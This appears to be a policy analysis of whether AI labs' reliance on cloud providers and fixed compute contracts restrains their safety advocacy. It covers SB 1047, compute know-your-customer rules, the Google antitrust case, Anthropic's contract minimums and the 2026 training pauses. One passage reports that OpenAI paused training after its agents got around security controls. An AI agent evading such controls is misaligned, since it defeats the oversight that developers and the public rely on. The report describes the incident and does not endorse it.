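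xAI is the most interesting case among the owners. In August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047. In 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the state replaced the law before any court had ruled on the suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The two laws had very different purposes, so Musk could consistently support one and oppose the other. Either way, owning data centers did not lead xAI to support regulation across the board.

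Google and Meta own their compute, yet they were among the labs least supportive of regulation in 2024 and 2025. This suggests that renting compute does not discourage safety advocacy strongly enough to outweigh everything else. Renting may still have a smaller effect, which would be easy to miss because Google and Meta had other reasons to resist regulation and there are only five labs to compare.

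### Other explanations for the labs' positions

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to build a company more focused on safety, and they may care about these laws enough to accept some risk to their compute. If so, Anthropic's behavior is a poor guide to how other labs that rent compute would act. A lab whose founders cared less might give in to much weaker pressure or never support a safety bill at all, and its silence would attract less attention. Albergotti also suggested that defying the White House could help Anthropic recruit researchers who admire its principles.

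Some critics think Anthropic supports regulation because it would limit the company's competition. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made this argument about Amodei's essay on the ban. The argument is weaker for SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have affected few startups directly. Google and Meta, which could afford to comply at least as easily as Anthropic, opposed the bill.

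A commercial motive could also hide the effect of dependence. A lab that expects to gain from a law may support it despite some fear of its provider, and an outsider would see only the support. The lab might have supported the law much more forcefully if it had owned its compute.

Private lobbying makes the public record less reliable in either direction. Anthropic's campaign against the ban became public because people familiar with it spoke to a journalist, and its 2026 draft bill because somebody leaked it. Anthropic declined to comment on the campaign. The draft bill contained nothing on Amodei's September call for slower AI development. Cimino said the idea was too new and that Anthropic was still working out whether it could become law.

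A lab may also stay silent on a bill for reasons unrelated to its cloud providers. In June 2025, after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Clark said that Anthropic had no official position and worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Three months later Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which placed similar duties on the same large developers, including Google. If fear of its providers had kept Anthropic from supporting the New York bill, the same fear should have kept it from supporting SB 53, so Clark's stated objections are probably the better explanation.

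## Public positions: rules that would bind the cloud providers themselves

If dependence on cloud providers restrains a lab's advocacy, the lab would probably hold back most on rules that cost those providers money. Anthropic's record on such rules is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to drop identity checks that would have burdened mainly cloud companies, and in 2025 it went to court to protect Google's investment in it. But that year it also supported federal limits on foreign data centers, even though Google had criticised those limits.

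### How the rules would work

A government that wants to know who is training the most powerful models can ask the companies that rent out the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who buy enough compute to train a frontier model, as banks already must with their own customers. Providers would also keep records on these customers and report any who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then tell the provider to refuse service.

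The threshold would be the total number of calculations a customer could perform. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this number without seeing the customer's code. If a customer rents 30,000 chips for 120 days and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the total is 86.4 million chip-hours and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶, so the provider would know that the customer might have crossed it. A customer could stay below the threshold at each provider by splitting its work among several, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate.

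*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should help enforce rules on AI developers. A provider could compare a lab's official report on a training run with its own usage records, or refuse to run a model that lacked a required licence. Providers can probably already distinguish training from everyday use of a model, but they can't tell what data a lab used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Heim and colleagues accept that developers could move to countries with looser rules, so the scheme would need support from other governments.

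| Measure | Cost to the provider | Cost to a large American lab |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | Paperwork and some lost sales | Almost none |
| Reports on all large training runs | Paperwork | A competitor tracks its training more closely |
| Duty to cut off customers who break the rules | Lost sales and possible lawsuits | Could lose its compute at short notice |
| Limits on training compute | Less demand for chips | Smaller models or slower progress |
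| Forced sale of stakes in labs | Loses future gains on the shares | Lower share price and harder fundraising |
| Limits on new data centers | Slower growth, though existing sites become more valuable | Scarcer and more expensive compute |

The ideal test of whether a lab defers to its cloud provider is a measure that is expensive for the provider and cheap for the lab. Identity checks on foreign customers come closest. Some of the other measures would increase the provider's power over the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, and a duty to cut off customers who break the rules would give them a legal reason to stop its training runs. A lab might oppose that duty because it distrusts its provider, and an outsider could easily mistake its opposition for deference to the provider.

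### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a limited version of these duties. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), they would also have had to report transactions with foreigners that could lead to the training of certain AI models. The reporting duty would have covered large models that someone could use for cyberattacks. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, pointed out that providers would have to judge for themselves whether a customer might be training such a model.

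Amazon's cloud business argued that the Commerce Department's proposed rule would not achieve its national security aims and could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). BSA, a software trade group to which Microsoft belongs, asked for changes to the rule (Inside Cybersecurity, *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements*, 2024).

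Not all the providers opposed the basic idea, though. Microsoft had suggested identity checks for AI customers in 2023, before Egan and Heim published their proposal. A company of Microsoft's size can handle the paperwork more easily than its smaller competitors. The i2Coalition, an association that includes cloud providers, told the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses.

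The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and it does not appear to have done so since. The proposal carried out parts of two presidential orders, according to Crowell & Moring. President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's order on AI, on his first day back in office. The identity checks still had a legal basis in the other, Trump's own January 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks, but the reports on AI training probably lost theirs.

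The proposal would have cost Amazon and Google money while requiring almost nothing of Anthropic or OpenAI. It might have helped the two labs by making it harder for Chinese competitors to rent American chips. Any comments the labs filed should be in the department's public records. If Anthropic supported the rule despite Amazon's objections, that would be strong evidence of independence. Opposition would be harder to interpret, since Anthropic might simply have agreed with Amazon that foreign customers would go elsewhere.

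Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, the California safety bill, is a partial substitute. In it, Anthropic objected that the bill's identity checks duplicated federal requirements. But the federal checks were then only a proposal and covered only foreign customers, while California's would have applied to anyone who bought enough compute. Because the argument was weak, it is somewhat more plausible that Anthropic was deferring to Amazon and Google. But Anthropic may have expected the federal rule to take effect soon, and a month later it told the governor that the burden of the checks was manageable.

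### Anthropic's defence of Google's investment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general internet search and in the text ads that appear with search results. That November the Justice Department and a group of states asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and any interest in a company that controlled an AI product. They worried that Google would use AI to protect its position in search. Google had by then invested about $3 billion in Anthropic, according to GZERO Media.

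Anthropic asked to take part in the Google case on February 14, 2025. In a filing quoted in MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025), it complained that the DOJ's proposal had taken it by surprise. It argued that a rushed sale could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, Anthropic also predicted an "unjustified windfall" for larger competitors, including Google's Gemini. It told the judge that it had "committed extensively" to Google and Amazon chips.

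Anthropic wanted to submit written testimony from Tom Brown, its chief compute officer. The Justice Department opposed the testimony but was willing to accept a friend-of-the-court brief. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reports that prosecutors believed there was no time to question Brown and obtain documents before the April hearing. MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention* (2025) reports that they also argued Google adequately represented Anthropic's interests.

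On March 7, three weeks after Anthropic's filing, the department dropped its demand for a forced sale. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites evidence, gathered before the hearing, that the measure "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still concerned that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Its explanation does not show how much Anthropic's filing contributed to the change.

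The department then argued that Anthropic's request was moot, as Law360's *DOJ Says Anthropic View Of Google Search Fix Is Now Moot* reports. Anthropic insisted that the court still needed to hear from it, now about the notice requirement. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reports that Mehta denied the request in early April.

Anthropic tried again on May 9, in a joint brief with the industry groups Engine Advocacy and TechNet, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says DOJ Proposal to Monitor Google's AI Investments Would Harm Competition*. In passages Godoy quoted, Anthropic warned that without Google's investments in companies like itself, "only the largest tech giants" would dominate frontier AI.

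Neither version took effect. Mehta rejected the notice requirement in September 2025 because his ruling against Google had not involved any illegal acquisition or joint venture (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He also let Google keep Chrome. Google appealed in January 2026, according to PPC Land, and the case was still before the appeals court in May, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief.

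### Was Anthropic defending its own funding or its provider?

Anthropic's interest in its own funding is enough to explain its first filing, even though the argument it made also helped Google. Almost any startup would resist a court order that forced a major shareholder to sell its stake quickly, even if the startup rented no compute from that shareholder. The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that weakening Anthropic would help much larger rivals and so cause "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to repair.

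The May brief looks more like a defence of Google, because the notice requirement would have let Google keep its shares. In a filing that month, the Department of Justice (2025) called the requirement "minimally burdensome". It would have extended existing merger rules to deals below the 2025 threshold of $126.4 million. Google was also a member of TechNet, which joined the brief.

But the requirement would also have affected Anthropic. US merger rules generally don't require notice when a company buys non-voting shares, such as Google's shares in Anthropic. Under the proposal, Google would have had to give notice of a very large investment in Anthropic and then wait at least 30 days. The wording also covered the expansion of an existing partnership, which might have included a new compute contract. A month's delay is minor compared with a forced sale, so Anthropic's persistence suggests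 that it valued its relationship with Google highly, though it doesn't show that Google asked for help.

If Anthropic filed a brief against remedies that would hurt Google but not affect Anthropic, such as the sale of Chrome, that would be a clearer sign of deference to Google. The arguments the press reported were about investments and partnerships.

OpenAI took the opposite side, which was also in its commercial interest. Its head of product, Nick Turley, testified that access to Google's search results and data would help OpenAI improve its products. OpenAI was also interested in buying Chrome. The press reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed in May to rent computing power from Google. Turley's testimony evidently did not prevent the deal, although Google had an unusually strong reason to behave well while a judge was deciding its punishment.

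Other companies were more nervous. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, testified that he appeared only under subpoena because his company "feared retribution from Google". He also said that phone makers and carriers were afraid to put such concerns in writing. Motorola's executives had written that they would be very exposed to retaliation from Google and wanted Microsoft to commit to supporting them.

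Mehta gave this evidence little weight because it included no example of actual retaliation. In the government's earlier antitrust case against Microsoft, the court had found that Microsoft threatened and retaliated against Apple and Intel. Mehta was deciding whether to order Google not to retaliate, so it made sense to ask whether Google ever had. But anticipatory restraint requires only that a company fears retaliation, so the testimony is more useful here than it was in court. However, Perplexity competes with Google and had an interest in tougher remedies, and the phone makers' fears were about payments and products, not their views on AI safety.

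### Cloud competition, compute limits and data centers

A lab might also ask competition authorities to investigate its provider. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and seeking a federal review of the companies' contract. The companies were then negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring, and they reached an agreement that October. If the report is right, OpenAI considered using a public complaint to put pressure on Microsoft, its largest provider, despite depending on it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the idea once it had a deal.

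Labs have occasionally supported limits on compute or on the progress it allows. In the May 2023 proposal for an international agency, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might agree to cap how much the most capable AI improves each year. Such a cap would have reduced future sales of computing power by Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud provider. But the suggestion was so far from becoming law that Microsoft had little reason to object.

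The January 2025 rule on chip exports directly limited cloud companies' foreign data centers. In March 2025 Google complained to the White House that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. The next month Anthropic publicly supported the rule, with some changes, even though Google was one of its two main suppliers and Judge Mehta had not yet decided what to do about Google's AI investments. Anthropic's support is the best evidence against the prediction that a lab will hold back when a measure costs its provider money.

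Like other export controls, the rule might have left more chips for Anthropic to rent, and a sudden change in Anthropic's long-held position would have attracted attention. Anthropic's position on the rule therefore shows that it will contradict Google when its own interests and established views conflict with Google's position. This is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would act on a new issue where it has no settled position.

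A lab's position on limits to data center construction is a poor test of whether dependence on cloud providers restrains its advocacy, because labs badly want more compute. In July 2025 Anthropic called for faster permits and estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electricity capacity by 2028. That October OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. A lab would have reason to oppose a moratorium even if it owned all its compute. New construction might also make labs less dependent on their current providers by easing the shortage.

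### Are labs quieter about providers than about models?

Labs' public campaigns have mostly concerned rules on models. No lab's support for identity checks or a shut-off duty is nearly as well known as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, California's transparency law. But a lab could have supported the Commerce Department's proposal in writing without most people noticing. The press covered California's bills nationally, whereas a specialist cybersecurity publication covered Amazon's comments on that proposal.

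Low political salience probably explains much of the difference. A lab with a small policy team will spend its time on bills that would bind it directly and have a good chance of passing. The federal identity checks would have applied only to foreign customers and never became a final rule. Dependence would predict a similar lack of interest, but not Anthropic's support for the export rule.

Lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation. A lab may know little about verifying a foreign company's identity, but few organisations know more about what a large training run looks like from a provider's side. Anthropic and OpenAI could have helped the government decide when a customer's chip use should trigger a report. They might have hesitated for commercial reasons, since explaining how to recognise a frontier training run could reveal something about their own.

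Labs could plausibly have honest objections to most of these measures. Amazon's warning about customers moving abroad resembles a problem that Heim and colleagues acknowledge, so a lab could share the concern without trying to please Amazon. A lab could also support strict rules on its own models without wanting Google or Microsoft to enforce them. The identity checks in SB 1047 are the one case where dependence on cloud providers explains Anthropic's position about as well as the alternatives do. Drafts of the July 2024 letter could show whether the request came from Anthropic's own staff or followed a conversation with Amazon or Google.

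## Public positions: calls to slow AI development while computing bills are fixed

Take-or-pay commitments can discourage a lab from slowing down even if no cloud provider complains, because the lab's income may fall while most of its compute bill stays the same. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in 2026, and both paused some of their own training.

### What Anthropic owes if it uses less

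According to Mint, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the $110 billion minimum in its Amazon contract, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Amazon must also have failed to fix the breach.

Google's contract has a similar shortfall clause. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes it from Anthropic's September draft: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Microsoft's contract is slightly more flexible because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom equipment leases unless the other defaults. SpaceX lets Anthropic leave at fairly short notice.

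Anthropic's narrow rights to exit its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft apply if a provider fails to supply it, but not if Anthropic decides for safety reasons that it needs less compute.

The cost of a short pause also depends on when the companies compare actual spending with the minimum. If they do so only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could spend little for three months and make up the difference years later. An annual comparison would leave it much less time to catch up.

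### The size of the monthly bill

Anthropic's November 10 amendment raised its minimum commitment to Microsoft from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion, with a possible maximum of $49.2 billion, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. The table uses the Microsoft contract's end date from the November 2 amendment, June 2033, rather than the September draft's date of May 2033.

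| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 (88 months) | $1.38 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 (120 months) | $0.92 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 (80 months) | $0.59 billion |
| All three | $278.5 billion | | $2.89 billion |

The three minimums come to about $34.6 billion a year. Anthropic pays as each block of capacity becomes available, so the actual payments will be uneven, probably lower at first and higher later.

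Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month, so the average minimum is about half of that. Its full compute and infrastructure bill that quarter was already higher than the minimum, at about $3.3 billion a month. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that this bill rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. Anthropic has already committed to pay an average of $5.9 billion a month in the year to September 2027, including leases and other suppliers, which is slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter.

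Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

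### Why a pause in training costs less than a pause in sales

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, so it can move at least some chips from research to customers. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds or more of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use. If that share held in the third quarter, stopping all this work for a month would free about $2.2 billion of capacity.

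Anthropic could sell some of that capacity, since it says demand has consistently exceeded its supply. In the first half of the year it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of compute that served paying customers. Extra capacity would probably earn less, because Anthropic presumably serves its most valuable customers first. But even if it moved only half of the freed capacity to customers and earned $2 per dollar of compute, the extra sales would be about $2.2 billion, as much as all the freed capacity cost. A short pause in training might therefore cost Anthropic very little at first.

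The larger cost comes later, when the next model is late. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters. If a six-week delay set that growth back by six weeks, monthly revenue would afterwards be about 16 percent lower than without the delay, or $0.9 billion lower at the third-quarter level. This estimate is high because some of the growth would have come from customers using existing models more. Anthropic would lose this revenue even if it rented every chip by the hour.

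A pause in sales would be much more expensive. If Anthropic stopped serving customers for a month, it would lose $5.7 billion in revenue. Fees to sales partners and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Even if Anthropic saved all of that, it would be about $4.6 billion worse off, and it would still owe the compute bill. It could use the idle chips for research, but that would bring in no money that month. Many customers would also move to a competitor, and some would not return.

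The cloud providers would have more reason to object if Anthropic stopped selling than if it stopped training. They would still receive their minimum payments during a pause in training, but if sales stopped, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose their fees on nearly half of Anthropic's sales, and their own customers would lose access to Claude.

Slowing down for a year or two would be harder to afford than a pause of a few weeks. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by half to cover those deals. The estimate probably includes the SpaceX lease, which Anthropic could give up.

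Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the public share sale, according to Hindustan Times. Together with the $131.8 billion it already held, this would cover almost three years of payments at the coming year's rate, if it had no other expenses. Anthropic could therefore afford a short pause, but the bills would make several years of weak growth dangerous.

### What the labs asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He argued that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

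Anthropic offered to act on its own by giving outside evaluators the same access to its models as its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other proposals depended on the government and other labs. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, he wanted the United States to regulate frontier models and, until it did, he wanted the labs to cooperate voluntarily under a legal waiver from the government. The labs would presumably need the waiver because agreements between competitors to limit production can break antitrust law.

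Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". A lab sacrifices almost nothing by endorsing a letter, so this is weak evidence of what either would give up.

Anthropic's S-1 is more cautious than the essay. According to Yeni Şafak, it warns that safety measures could make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of less careful competitors. Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but considers the rest of the plan useless unless the whole industry takes part. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do more of the work of building AI. A prospectus has to persuade investors that the company will grow, so Anthropic would probably play down any willingness to give up sales.

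Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, called for a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety work. The rule limits how a lab uses a new model in its own research, so the lab could keep selling its existing models and paying its compute bills.

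Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists Amodei's reasons as the risk that authoritarian states would get ahead, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The list doesn't include compute bills, but Amodei would have little reason to mention them in an essay about protecting the public, even if they affected his thinking.

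### What the labs paused

The pauses are better evidence than the essays, because they could cost the labs money or part of their lead:

- **February to June 2026:** Anthropic held back its Mythos model. Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.
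- **September 2026:** OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models after its agents had got around security controls. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.
- **November 2026 to January 2027:** Anthropic delayed by at least six weeks the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

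Anthropic says it delayed pretraining to improve the model's alignment and protect the trained model from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial", given that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

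Six weeks of the average minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would total about $4 billion. Anthropic probably kept most of the chips busy with customers and other research, in which case the delay wasted far less than that. Moving staff may have been a greater sacrifice, since a lab can't quickly hire another hundred people with the same experience.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. The blog still accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

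Anthropic also continued to release products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, though by the end of the month it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei's second essay appeared, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors expected the delay to cost the company nothing.

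OpenAI's pauses were more clearly reactions to things that had gone wrong. It had reason to expect lawsuits and regulation if its agents caused more damage, and these could easily have cost it more than idle chips. It has promised cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars, although less is known about what it would owe them if it used less computing. The pauses at both companies suggest that a lab with large compute commitments can still halt some of its training for a few weeks without waiting for its competitors. They are poor evidence of whether either lab would accept a year-long pause.

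### How the cloud companies and Nvidia responded

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to a photo caption in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Wanting everyone to slow down is consistent with refusing to do so alone, but Google's support had not yet required it to give up anything.

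Elon Musk responded to Amodei's essay by posting "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. The post did not mention that SpaceX earns rent from data centers it leases to Anthropic.

For Microsoft and Nvidia, the best evidence is their deals with Anthropic. Microsoft's minimum contract with Anthropic grew by $2.3 billion after the September essay, and Google's grew by $6.8 billion between October 26 and November 10. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company also bought shares in Anthropic's November placement. The reported terms contain no condition about Anthropic's views on the pace of AI. The companies may have believed that a slowdown was unlikely, or that Anthropic would need just as many chips to serve customers during one.

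Some of Anthropic's funding depends on continued expansion. Amazon's payments are tied to capacity milestones. AMD may also buy Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic installs AMD's chips, according to Observer. These are financing terms rather than responses to Amodei's essay, but if Anthropic slowed its expansion, it might receive the money later or not at all, even if no one at Amazon or AMD objected.

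### Do fixed bills explain the preference for slowing down together?

Fixed bills might push a lab towards measures that bind every lab. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers to OpenAI and Google and still owe its suppliers the same amount. If all the labs slowed down together, fewer customers would leave, and Anthropic could pay its bills from sales of existing models. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) similarly argues that a lab that slows down alone gives up its market position without stopping its rivals, and that long-term financing makes restraint harder with each new data center.

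But competition could explain why a lab prefers a collective pause to pausing alone, even without fixed computing bills. A lab that rented its chips by the hour would also lose customers if it slowed down alone, and it would save some money on compute during either kind of pause. A fixed bill makes both kinds more expensive, so it can't by itself explain the preference.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models became too powerful for its safeguards, and dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that a commitment by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The timing also points to competition more than to computing bills. Anthropic had already committed $30 billion to Microsoft, but it signed its much larger contracts with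 Amazon and Google after dropping the promise. Still, Kaplan may not have given every reason, and Anthropic may have expected its bills to grow.

Google supported a collective slowdown while it kept releasing models, even though it owns its compute and owes no cloud company a minimum payment. This suggests that a lab can prefer collective measures without depending on an outside provider. Google still has to pay for its own data centers, though, so fixed costs may have influenced its position too.

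The bills probably matter more for how long a slowdown a lab will accept and what it will stop. Anthropic has delayed a training run, held back new models, and proposed a waiting period on using new models for research. All of these measures let it keep selling its existing models. A lab worried about its compute bill would choose such measures, but so would a lab that cared about profit for any other reason, or one that believed AI building AI was the main danger.

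New contracts could help show whether computing bills or worry about competitors keeps Anthropic from supporting a longer slowdown. Suppose Amazon and Google agreed to suspend Anthropic's minimum payments during any slowdown required by law. If the bills had been holding Anthropic back, it should then support a longer slowdown. If it was mainly worried about competitors, the change would make little difference, because a law that bound every American lab would already have removed much of that worry. Competition from China would remain in either case, and Amodei could still cite it as a reason to oppose a long pause.

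## Studies from other industries: does funding or custom restrain speech?

Economists and medical researchers have studied whether money changes what charities, newspapers and drug trial researchers say. Most of the careful studies find that organisations treat a company more favourably when they take its money, though the effects are often modest. In almost every study the speaker receives the money, whereas an AI lab pays its cloud provider.

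### Does money change speech, or only go to those who already agree?

Companies tend to fund people who share their views, so funded organisations would sound like their funders even if the money had no influence. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the influence of money from shared views. They matched comments that organisations sent to US federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016 with grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. Their data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 charities.

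The researchers first looked at how often a company and a charity commented on the same rule in the same year. Any given pair did so only about once in 570 years of data. Pairs with a recent grant did so much more often, but mostly because of which charities the companies chose to fund. When the researchers compared each pair only with itself in other years, almost nine-tenths of the difference disappeared.

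The remaining effect was large relative to the low starting point. A grant in the same or the previous year was associated with a 76 percent increase in the chance that the company and the charity would both comment on the same rule. The increase was 46 percent in a stricter model that allowed for changes in how active each company and charity was. In that model, grants made the year after a comment had no such link, which is evidence against shared interests being the whole explanation.

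The researchers also compared the vocabulary of the comments. After a grant, the charity's comment was closer to the company's by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), which is a small shift. When they compared each pair of charity and company only with itself, the estimate rose to 6.1 percent but was less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large 5 to 10 percent of the time. Similar words don't guarantee similar opinions, and a separate test of how negative the comments were found no sign that grants brought the two sides' attitudes closer together.

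Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. A charity may change its comment in return for money, which they call "comments-for-sale". Or a company may give money to a charity that happens to agree with it at the time, and the charity can then afford to write a comment. The second interpretation would hardly apply to Anthropic, which can pay for its own policy staff. Most corporate giving is probably unrelated to politics, since Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3 percent of it may be politically motivated.

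Advertising raises a similar problem, because a company with good products may advertise more and earn better reviews. The magazine Consumer Reports accepts no advertising, yet the mutual funds it recommended also tended to come from companies that advertised heavily. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, therefore tested whether advertising in a particular publication made favourable mentions there more likely, after allowing for the funds' past returns, fees, size, ratings and total advertising.

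A study of three personal finance magazines found that advertising influenced which funds they recommended between 1997 and 2002. At Money, an extra $1 million of advertising by a fund company was associated with a 0.2 percentage point increase in each of its funds' chances of being recommended, compared with a typical chance of 0.5 percent. The researchers estimated that advertisers' funds had displaced eight or nine others from Money's yearly list of 100, and had displaced others in more than a fifth of favourable mentions at Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney. The result held when they allowed for the funds' later performance, though they acknowledge that they can't completely rule out other explanations.

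The displaced funds later performed about as well as the advertisers' funds. With so many similar funds available, an editor could favour an advertiser with little harm to readers, perhaps without realising it. Similarly, a lab's policy staff choosing between several reasonable versions of a law might pick the one their cloud provider prefers and still believe they had given honest advice.

Medical research provides the largest body of evidence. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical-review network Cochrane, combined 75 papers on company sponsorship. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often than other studies. If 60 of every 100 other studies were favourable, for example, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would be.

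Part of the gap may come from which trials companies fund, which treatments they compare their own with, and which results they publish. But Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often. This is better evidence that funding affects speech, because it compares each study's conclusions with its own results. However, a drug company often designs the trial and may employ some of the authors, which gives it far more control over the text than a cloud provider has over a lab's letter to lawmakers.

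### Silence is harder to measure than praise

A lab that deferred to its provider would probably leave something unsaid, so studies of omission are more relevant than studies of praise. Reuter and Zitzewitz's magazine study provides little evidence of omission, since it found no statistically significant drop in negative mentions of advertisers' funds. Bertrand and colleagues found that charities commented more after a grant. They considered whether companies were paying "hush money" to silence experts, but thought their results on expert charities suggested otherwise.

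*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence of omission. It examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Carmakers want little coverage of their recalls, but readers want to know if their cars are dangerous, so a newspaper that covers an advertiser's recalls less is unlikely to be doing it to please its readers.

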